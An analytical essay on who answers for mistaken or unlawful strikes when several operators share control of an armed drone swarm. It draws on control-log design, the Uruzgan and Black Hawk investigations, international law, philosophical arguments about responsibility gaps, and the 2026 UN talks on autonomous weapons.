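There seems to be no public investigation of a mistaken strike by an armed swarm, so the evidence comes from two American strikes in Afghanistan that each relied on a single drone. In one, crewed helicopters fired the weapons. The timings in the swarm example are illustrative.

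### The decisions within an attack

An attack involves at least seven decisions. In the strike on the rocket launcher, they might be divided like this:

| Decision | Who might make it |
|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Software on one drone, which marks a shape under some trees |
| Identifying it | An image analyst at brigade headquarters, who decides that the shape is a launcher |
| Proposing it as a target | The sergeant |
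| Approving the attack | The brigade officer |
| Assigning a drone | Software, which picks the nearest armed drone |
| Releasing the weapon | The second operator, after the handover |
| Declining to abort | Anyone who could still stop the attack and lets it continue |

For a one-way attack drone, releasing the weapon means committing the drone to its final dive. A soldier operating one small drone alone may make all seven decisions within seconds, but when several operators share a swarm, different people can make them without ever speaking to each other.

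The decision not to abort is the hardest to trace. An operator who checks the target and lets the attack continue may leave the same record as one who is looking at another screen. A log can show only who could have stopped the attack, how long they had to do so, and what information was available to them.

### What a control record needs

A control record is a time-stamped log of who held control of each drone, what orders it received and who approved those orders. The record should cover every drone for the whole mission, including any period when no one held control of it, and name the person at each station.

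The record of each order needs to show who sent it, which drone it was meant for, when it was sent and when it arrived, and whether the drone carried it out. Rejected orders are worth keeping too, because a rejected halt order may be the only proof that somebody tried to stop an attack.

A log entry that reads only "strike approved" leaves out the limits of the approval. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Investigators would need the target description, the permitted area, any conditions and the expiry time to judge whether the commander had approved a hunt for individual tanks.

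They also need to know what each station displayed, which may be much less than the swarm as a whole had detected. Saving each drone's video once and logging which pictures appeared on which screen takes the least storage. At two megabits per second, twelve drones produce about 11 gigabytes of video an hour. A control station can easily store that, though jamming may make it hard for the drones to transmit.

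When software labels a target or picks a drone, the record should include the software version, the information it used and the options it rejected, so that investigators can rerun the choice. The record should also identify who set the rule behind that choice, such as always sending the nearest armed drone. A replicated order log would preserve the orders, but not what people saw or the limits of their approval.

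### What military policy requires

US policy is less specific. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that the people concerned can inspect, audit and understand a weapon's technology and the data it uses, in proportion to the consequences of an unintended attack. Scharre (2023), writing for CNAS, notes that this requirement was new and connects it to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

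This requirement concerns the technology more than the people using it. A force could meet it with auditable software and still have no record of which operator saw a warning. The directive does not appear to specify what a log of an attack must contain. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, include traceability but are just as general. The White House ordered an update to the US directive in June 2026, and that update would be a sensible place to list the minimum contents of a log.

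### Wrong clocks and missing logs

Investigators also have to combine logs from many machines, each with its own clock. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour, so the bigger danger is a clock that somebody set wrongly. Events within one log usually stay in order, but a wrong clock can reverse the order of events from different logs.

The logged times of messages between two machines show roughly how far apart their clocks are. Suppose a station logs sending an order at 1:00:05 and the drone logs receiving it at 1:00:03. An order can't arrive before the station sends it, so the drone's clock must be at least two seconds behind. If the drone logs its reply at 1:00:04 and the station receives it at 1:00:07, the drone's clock is at most three seconds behind. Further exchanges can narrow the range.

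A one-way attack drone usually destroys its own log when it hits the target, so it should send copies of its entries to the holder and to neighbouring drones during the flight, with short text entries before video. Jamming may still block the last few entries. Investigators should then treat the holder as unknown for the period those entries would have covered, because the drone may have switched stations in that time.

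Different units may also describe the same event in different terms. One log might list radio call signs, another station numbers, and a third job titles. Even the same title can be ambiguous, since "swarm commander" meant different jobs in DARPA's two teams. Entries would be much easier to match if every unit used the same number for each approved attack.

### A strike traced second by second

Suppose the brigade officer has delegated engagement authority to operator A, who is about to hand the swarm to operator B in another vehicle. The drones accept a halt command only from the operator who currently controls them, and the crews have no rule against handing over a drone while it is attacking.

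| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:40:00 | A approves a strike on the launcher, valid for two minutes and only if no civilians are within 100 metres |
| 2:40:04 | Software assigns drone 7, the nearest armed drone |
| 2:40:06 | Drone 7 begins its attack from 1,200 metres away |
| 2:40:30 | Drone 7 switches from A's station to B's. Video from drone 3, which is watching the launcher, still goes only to A |
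| 2:40:33 | B's screen lists an approved strike in progress, and B accepts it |
| 2:40:41 | On A's screen, two civilians walk up to the launcher |
| 2:40:48 | A orders a halt, which drone 7 rejects because A is no longer the holder |
| 2:40:52 | A calls B by radio, but B is talking on another channel |
| 2:41:06 | Drone 7 hits the launcher and kills both people |

A log that recorded only who had control would identify B, who had control for the last 36 seconds. B was wrong to accept the attack without asking to see the target. But B did not choose or approve the target, and never had the picture that showed the two people.

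The full record shows that A approved the attack before anyone was near the launcher, and that A's condition stopped being met at 2:40:41. Seven seconds later A tried to stop the drone, but no longer had the power to. The strike can also be traced through the record to people in neither vehicle, including whoever allowed a handover that didn't include the video and whoever set the drones to reject a halt from anyone but the holder.

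Losing a single entry could make the record misleading. If the rejected halt and the radio call were missing, A would seem to have watched the two people for 25 seconds and done nothing. B would seem to have ignored them if there were no log of what each station displayed.

A wrong clock could mislead investigators too. If A's clock was 15 seconds fast, the people really appeared at 2:40:26, while A still had control and could have stopped the drone. Investigators can check the clocks against the handover, which both A's station and the drone logged. If both logged it at 2:40:30, their clocks agree. If A's station logged it at 2:40:45 instead, A's clock was 15 seconds ahead of the drone's, and the people appeared before the handover.

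### How the US Army reconstructed the Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. Intercepted radio messages suggested the Taliban were preparing to attack them. A gunship crew spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, and a Predator crew in Nevada tracked the vehicles for more than three hours. At 8:46 a.m. two Kiowa helicopters destroyed three vehicles full of civilians. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, reports that village elders identified 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16.

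The Predator did not fire, so identifying who controlled it at the moment of impact would not reveal who ordered the strike. The Special Forces ground commander approved the attack and the helicopter crews carried it out, but both relied on what others had told them.

HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, describes how analysts in Florida shared the work. One watched the video while another typed conclusions for the "screeners", who sent them by chat to a coordinator in Nevada. The coordinator read them to the Predator's pilot, who radioed an air controller beside the ground commander. An observation could pass through five people between the analyst and the commander.

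Some observations changed as they were relayed, and others never arrived. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory published by Geographical Imaginations, uses the Army's file to trace the exchanges. At 5:38 a.m. the analysts reported two children, whom the pilot described to the controller as "possible children". About two hours later the pilot called them early teenagers, then reported only one adolescent.

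At 7:10 the chief analyst wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. Nobody passed this assessment to the controller, although the pilot had recently said that the crew couldn't yet tell whether the vehicles were leaving or outflanking the troops.

The helicopter crews could not see the Predator's video. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the crews received the request as a call from troops already in a fight. The log of the duty officer who passed on the request does not contain the special term for a precautionary one.

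General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered an investigation into 20 questions. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Major General Timothy McHale's team took sworn statements, studied the radio transcripts and watched video from the drone and the helicopters. Their timeline ran 66 feet around the walls of a hangar. The file is about 2,000 pages long and includes 57 interviews.

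The interviews revealed things that a log could not. A colonel at Bagram, a US base, had pressed for a strike because he believed the vehicles were still heading for Khod. A symbol in the corner of the drone's video showed that they were going south-west, but he admitted to investigators that he had missed it. A log of his display would have shown only that the symbol was on the screen.

The investigators could not determine whether the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar missed a chance to abort the strike. Officers there had agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, after a military lawyer saw no sign of hostile intent, but the ground commander did not know about this plan. He testified that he had told headquarters between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to clear the Kiowas to attack. An officer on duty there insisted that headquarters would have stopped him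 if he had. The available transcripts of the commander's reports ended at 6:50, so the investigators could not verify his account.

### What the Army found and whom it punished

McHale found fault at several levels. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists poor analysis by the command posts and inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew, who ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The ground commander had waited several hours before attacking but still did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. According to Holder, McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

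McChrystal issued letters of reprimand to four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and letters of admonishment to two junior officers. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

McHale's Army investigation could criticise the Predator crew but not recommend discipline for them, because they belonged to the Air Force. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate. In a statement that June, the US Air Force (2010) said the report identified problems in both ground and air units. Some of the people behind a strike may also be civilians. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised to learn that a civilian contractor had overseen the analysts in Florida. If several services or allies shared a swarm, it could likewise be impossible for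 a single investigation to discipline everyone involved.

### Do logs put the blame on the wrong person?

One objection to detailed logs is that they mostly capture what is easy to record, and the main Uruzgan transcript supports this. It includes everything the Predator crew said among themselves, including swearing and hopes for a strike, but it includes other people only when they spoke to the crew by radio. It does not show what the ground commander and the air controller said to each other.

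According to Geographical Imaginations, most later critics have relied on that transcript, and some have held the crew solely responsible. The crew's commanding officer protested that the controller had favoured a strike from the start. Gregory's essay finds merit in both views, because the crew adopted an assumption others had already made and then strengthened it.

Logs might also lead investigators to blame the last operator. The Uruzgan strike is weak evidence for this, because the helicopter crews fired the weapons but the published findings focus on the people who informed and supported the ground commander. Investigators could look beyond the crews partly because they had interviews and records from several units.

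A Predator strike killed two Americans in Afghanistan in April 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that an analyst in Indiana noticed three figures, who turned out to be Americans, firing away from a Marine convoy under attack. Staff in California thought the shots were going towards the convoy and did not pass the analyst's view to the pilot.

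The official report placed much of the blame on a lieutenant on the ground, who could have called off the missile at any time before it was fired. The criticism had a basis, because the lieutenant had lost track of where some of the troops were, but the analyst had a better idea than the lieutenant of which way the figures were shooting. The report concluded that nobody had been culpably negligent.

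Replaying a recording can also make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. When the pilot watched the video again, the gunfire was clearly going away from the road, and the pilot couldn't understand how it had seemed to go the other way. Investigators can pause and rewind, but the pilot had only about eight minutes between reporting the flashes and receiving permission to fire.

These problems are a good reason to record more of the chain of command. If an operator's station records everything people say, the command post that approves attacks should too. Investigators should also examine all seven decisions before they blame anyone.

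However, more recording may lead operators who expect a disciplinary board to read every remark to keep their doubts to themselves or raise them on an unrecorded channel. After a crash, the US Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose report it publishes. Armed forces could do the same after a mistaken swarm strike, though the families of the dead would have good reason to object if only the confidential report gave a full account.

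## Who answers for an unlawful strike when several people held control?

The state whose forces carry out an unlawful strike is almost always responsible for it under international law, but convicting a person is much harder. A court must find someone who intended the attack or knew what it would do, or a commander who failed to control such a person. When several operators share a swarm, each may have only part of the knowledge or power that a conviction requires.

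No court appears to have tried anyone over a strike by a drone swarm under shared control. The law described here comes from treaties and from cases about ground troops. The closest examples involve crewed aircraft.

### Intent and knowledge

Two treaties matter most. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, limits how armed forces may attack. The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try. Britain and Australia have joined both treaties, but the United States has joined neither and tries its soldiers mainly under its own military law.

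Suppose the object that an officer approved as a rocket launcher is really a lorry carrying drainage pipes, and the drone kills its civilian driver. To convict somebody of a war crime under the Rome Statute, prosecutors would have to show that:

1. the victim was a civilian, or the attack on a military target caused clearly excessive harm to civilians;
2. the accused carried out the attack, ordered it or helped with it; and
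3. the accused meant to attack civilians, or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive.

Most cases like this one would fail at the third step, because an honest mistake about the target removes the intent. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read as including recklessness, or knowingly taking a risk. Recklessness is usually not enough under the Rome Statute. An operator who suspects that a target is wrong and accepts the strike without checking might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's reading but not under the Rome Statute.

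A strike can also break the terms of its approval without breaking the law. In the second-by-second example, operator A approved the strike only if no civilians were within 100 metres, and the drone killed two people beside a real launcher. A court might decide that two deaths were not excessive in relation to destroying a launcher that was about to fire. An army could still punish whoever ignored the condition, but for disobeying an order rather than for a war crime.

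The intent requirement has mattered in practice. In October 2015, a crewed US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted nobody. General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

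### Knowledge in one vehicle, control in another

In the lorry example, operator A might approve the attack and then hand the drone to operator B. A still receives video of the lorry, but B receives only a line of text that reads "approved strike". If A now sees the pipes, A knows about them but no longer controls the drone. A single operator who had both the knowledge and the control, and let the attack go ahead, could be guilty of a war crime. But a court can't convict either A or B by combining A's knowledge with B's control.

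| What happens | Who might be criminally responsible |
|---|---|
| A sees the pipes before the handover and sends the drone anyway | A |
| A sees them after the handover and says nothing | A's position is unclear, and B is probably not responsible |
| A warns B, who understands the warning and lets the attack continue | B |
| A tries to warn B but can't get through | Neither |
| B suspects a mistake but accepts the strike without looking | B, if recklessness is enough |

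In the second case, A approved the attack in good faith and has since lost the power to stop the drone, but could have radioed a warning. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires that an attack be cancelled once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The article assigns the duty to verify targets to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify who must cancel an attack. The most sensible reading is that this duty falls on anyone who has the information and some means of acting on it. That would include A, though it is much less certain that A's silence would be a crime.

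Courts can convict people who commit a crime together, even if each did only part of it, but only if they shared a criminal plan. Operators do not meet this requirement merely by sharing control of a swarm.

### Which commander had effective control?

A commander can be guilty of an unlawful strike without ordering it. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under them. Under article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have alerted them to it, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute has a similar rule that also covers a military commander who "should have known".

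These rules apply to control over people, not drones. The Yugoslavia tribunal's test is whether the superior had the material ability to prevent the crime or punish the person who committed it. The battalion commander who lent out the twelve drones still commands the unit that owns them, but has no power over an infantry sergeant who misuses them. The sergeant's own commander has that power, even without ever having seen the drones' video.

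It is harder to decide whether the brigade officer with engagement authority controlled the crews. The officer can prevent a crime by refusing an attack, but may have no authority to discipline either crew. A court would probably look at whether the crews obeyed the officer's other orders. If both always did, the officer had real control, even if the organisation chart did not show it.

A handover can also make the timing uncertain. In 2003 the tribunal's appeals judges ruled three to two that a commander was not criminally responsible for failing to punish crimes subordinates committed before the commander took over. Suppose the sergeant's company moves to a different battalion at 1:00, an hour after an unlawful strike. The new battalion commander could investigate but, under that ruling, would not be criminally liable for failing to. The old battalion commander was in charge during the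 strike but no longer has the sergeant to question.

This problem usually doesn't arise when drones pass to another station, because every operator stays under the same commander. It arises when the crews also move to a new commander.

A bigger obstacle is that article 28 requires a crime that the commander failed to prevent. If neither A nor B had the required intent, the article does not apply to their commanders, however carelessly those commanders set up the handover. Dividing knowledge among operators can therefore protect their commanders as well.

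A commander's distance from the forces involved makes a conviction less likely. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate in another country. A commander whose drones operate from an ally's vehicle could make a similar argument.

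### The state

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for breaches where the case demands it. If A and B belong to the same army, the state is responsible whichever of them held control.

A state must still have breached the law to be responsible for the strike. Lawyers disagree about whether it does so when its forces take every feasible precaution and make an honest mistake. But the claim to have taken every precaution looks weak if the handover was badly arranged. An army that could have passed on the video of the lorry but did not has failed to take a precaution, even if nobody in either vehicle was to blame.

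State responsibility is hard to enforce. Victims' families can rarely find a court that will hear their claim, and governments often make payments after a strike without accepting any obligation to pay. These payments also do little to make officers more careful in future strikes.

### Handing a swarm to an ally

Allies who share a swarm are bound by different treaties and rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are a force's own instructions on when it may attack, and they are often stricter than the law. Suppose operator A's country requires live video of a target within the past minute, while operator B's lets its crews attack any vehicle on an intelligence list. If A approves a strike and then hands the drone to B, A means that the target met the video requirement, but B may take "approved" to mean only that the vehicle is on the list.

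Both states may be responsible for what happens after a handover. The usual guide is the set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state that knowingly helps another to break the law can be responsible for helping, so A's country could not deny responsibility if it handed over an armed drone for an attack it knew to be unlawful. If A's country lends a whole crew to B's country, and the crew acts under the exclusive direction of B's country, responsibility for the crew's actions can move to B's country.

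Individuals may also face different courts. The International Criminal Court can try citizens of its member states, and anyone accused of a crime on a member's territory. If the strike took place outside any member state, the court could have jurisdiction over a British operator but not over an American who took over the same drone.

Coalitions have a partial precedent for this in crewed aviation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British and Australian officers at the coalition's air headquarters could use a "red card" to refuse a target for their own country's aircraft. That worked because an aircraft kept its nationality for the whole mission. A drone that passes from one ally to another has no fixed nationality in practice, so an approval should end when control crosses to another country. The receiving force would then approve the attack again under its own rules. This would take time,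 so a coalition that expects to attack within minutes of a handover would do better to agree on one set of rules beforehand.

### Four arguments about blame

Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades, and some of their arguments have little to do with machines.

Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson judged each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the others did, and blaming the whole group, because that can let every member off. On his view, an operator who had time to check can't escape blame by saying they assumed another operator had done so.

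The main difficulty for Thompson's approach is that everyone may have acted reasonably. In the lorry case, A followed the handover procedure and B accepted a properly approved strike, but the driver still died. In later work, Thompson partly answers this by looking for the people responsible for designing the organisation, such as whoever wrote a procedure that handed over control without the operator's picture of the situation.

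In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks who could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a machine that chooses its own targets. The programmer could not have predicted what the machine would learn to do, and the commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would mean nothing, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Other writers call this absence of anyone to blame a "responsibility gap".

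The usual reply is that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow anticipated this and thought it unfair to the commander if the machine really made its own choices. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that societies already accept small risks from bridges and medicines, without always having somebody to blame for each death, provided the people in charge keep the risk low enough. That argument is persuasive for a rare malfunction but less so for a weapon that often misidentifies people.

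A recent strike in Ukraine tests these claims. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz about ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier. Their maker said software had identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law depends too heavily on a human soldier making a deliberate choice. But the maker's remark would make responsibility easier to establish, because anyone who launches drones knowing they will kill everybody in an area can hardly claim to be surprised when a civilian there dies. Sparrow's problem is more serious when the drones do something nobody expected.

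In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions meant to prevent such a gap. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

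Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, but shared control can divide them between people. An engineer may know that the software confuses pipes with rockets but not that anyone is about to use it. B knows who will be blamed but not how the software fails. A good handover briefing would help. But a designer could satisfy the condition even if both operators were badly informed, so "at least one" person seems too low a standard for a strike that depends on several.

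Madeleine Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the system keeps its reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. In the swarm, B would be the person most likely to be blamed in this way.

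Elish's argument is a warning, not proof that the nearest person is always innocent. B accepted a strike without asking to see the target. People further from the strike can also be blamed, as they were after the Uruzgan strike.

The four arguments differ in whether they need several operators, an autonomous weapon, or both.

| Argument | One operator with a highly autonomous swarm | Several operators with drones that choose nothing |
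|---|---|---|
| Thompson's many hands | Applies among designers and commanders | Applies fully |
| Sparrow's responsibility gap | Applies fully | Does not apply |
| The tracing condition | Fails if nobody understands the software | Usually met, but perhaps not by the operator in control |
| Elish's crumple zone | Applies fully | Can apply if the last operator takes the blame for earlier decisions |

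Better handovers can therefore reduce Thompson's problem while doing almost nothing about Sparrow's, which arises when a swarm selects its own targets, even if one person commands it from take-off to landing.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and several Kurds. Many people contributed to the shootdown, but no weapon selected its own target.

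A US radar aircraft with a crew of 19 was supposed to track everything flying in the area. One controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone, and another for aircraft inside it. When the helicopters entered the zone, nobody told them to switch to the fighters' radio frequency. They stayed on the first controller's frequency, although they were now the second controller's responsibility. Their identification equipment was also transmitting the code for flights outside the zone.

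The fighter pilots found the helicopters on radar and reported an unknown contact. A controller replied that nothing was showing there. The pilots flew past to identify them, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and fired. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former Army officer, traced the shootdown to small departures from procedure that had come to seem normal to the people involved.

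The Air Force charged one of the pilots and several of the radar aircraft's crew, then dropped the charges against all but Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers. A court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty in June 1995. The head of the Air Force later barred both pilots and several crew members from flying or controlling duties for at least three years.

The case supports the worry that dividing a task can leave nobody clearly in charge of it. The helicopters had changed areas without a complete handover, much as a drone can enter a new unit's airspace while still taking orders from the old one. The case also shows that the need to prove intent isn't the only obstacle to a conviction. The Air Force brought charges that don't require intent to kill, including dereliction and negligent homicide, and still did not obtain a conviction.

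But the parallel is loose. The controllers guided the helicopters but didn't fly them, and the helicopters were shot down, not used as weapons. It was clear who had fired, because two pilots had looked at the target and pulled the trigger. The case also concerned deaths by friendly fire, which fall under military discipline and not the law on attacking civilians.

One acquittal is also weak evidence about who deserved blame, since a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt against the particular person on trial. The careers that ended or stalled afterwards suggest the Air Force still held people responsible.

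### Responsibility under the US directive

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, still the latest public version, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the laws of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive's wording suits shared control fairly well. The brigade officer authorises the strike, the sergeant directs the drones and the second operator flies them, so the duty of care applies to all three. But the directive doesn't specify which of them must check the target after a handover, or who becomes responsible for an approval that a predecessor obtained. Because it is department policy and not a criminal statute, a prosecutor would still need to charge an offence under military law, such as dereliction.

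### What the UN expert group agreed

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing elements for a possible agreement.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the report's description of the weapons it covers as combinations of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that in a network, the parts that find, confirm and attack a target may change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. A handover has a similar effect, because it connects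 the swarm to a different set of stations and sensors.

Whether a strike counts as using an autonomous weapon also depends on who picked the target. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system picks the objects within it, the system still falls under the definition. A kill box for "any tank" would therefore normally count as using an autonomous weapon, while an attack on one tank formation that the brigade had picked out might not.

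On responsibility, the clearest wording is in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December. It has three main points:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".
- States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control".
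- States must have effective internal ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war.

These ideas seem to have stayed in the draft until close to the end. The day before adoption, Armenia welcomed the revised draft's "responsible human chain of command and control", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Another delegation supported the point about machines, according to a second United Nations transcript. But the chair had also cut one of the closing paragraphs, probably the one on investigations, to its essentials to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

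The draft addresses Sparrow's worry more directly than Thompson's. A ban on transferring responsibility to machines does not settle whether A or B is responsible. The phrase "a responsible chain" also implies there is only one. The chains of command of two companies in the same brigade meet at brigade headquarters. Two allies' chains may meet only in a coalition headquarters with limited power over either, and an investigator would have to follow both.

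Campaigners thought the draft should go further. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group in March, argued that responsibility is only possible if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), wanted states to keep a requirement for the weapons to be predictable and traceable. Traceability would also help with shared control, provided it covered people's decisions as well as the software's.

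The report is not law. Before its adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to human control set no standard beyond existing law. That is one government's reading, but other delegations also stressed that they had no mandate to write a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the group's progress.

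### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to prepare an "instrument", but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding.

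The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2:00 on the last morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both. The United States had favoured voluntary norms.

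Løvold, whose organisation Lex International works on international law and weapons, is openly critical of the result. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Both views have some merit, because the group can now draft a text, but Russia and the United States can each still stop it from becoming binding. JURIST reports that 98 states support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, so some of them may pursue a treaty elsewhere.

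None of the accounts of the conference mentions a proposal on handovers or on several operators sharing a weapon. For at least the next two years, responsibility for a shared swarm will depend on the existing laws of war and on whatever rules each armed force writes for itself.

### One named commander or shared responsibility?

The simplest rule for a force would be to name one commander who answers for each attack. Britain does something similar for the safety of military aircraft. After a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, a review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave criticised how responsibility for its safety had been divided. The armed forces then introduced "duty holders", named officers who are personally accountable for the risks to life in the flying they oversee.

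Naming one person to be in charge of a strike gives that person a reason to ask awkward questions before the attack. It also gives operators someone to call. Knowing who is in charge is useful whether or not people slack when they share a task, and the evidence that they do is thin.

Naming a commander risks moving Elish's "moral crumple zone" from the operators to a more senior officer. An officer who can't see the target, reach the crew or stop the drone would take the blame without being able to prevent the strike. Naming a commander also doesn't establish criminal intent. If the commander honestly believed that the lorry was a launcher, a court would have no more reason to convict than if no commander had been named.

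Other writers would spread responsibility more widely. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argued that the people who build, authorise and use these weapons can share it, much as soldiers and their superiors already do. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposed making states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would add enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that make them.

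Shared responsibility better fits the facts of a strike like the one on the lorry, since several people contributed to it. They don't necessarily split the blame, because if A and B both knew an attack was wrong and each could have stopped it, both are fully responsible. The practical weakness is that a rule requiring five people to be careful may not make clear, before an attack, which of them should make the last check.

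A force can use both approaches because they apply at different times. One named commander should be responsible for each attack while it is happening. Afterwards, investigators should examine everyone who contributed, and the state should pay compensation for an unlawful strike whether or not they find a culprit. Crootof's proposal would extend that payment to cases where fault is hard to prove, which are the cases shared control complicates most.

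The named commander would be only a scapegoat without a current picture of the target, a working link to whoever holds control, and the power to halt the attack. Each attack should have its own named commander, rather than one for the whole swarm, because nobody can follow ten attacks at once. At a handover, the first commander would stay responsible for each attack until the second had accepted it.
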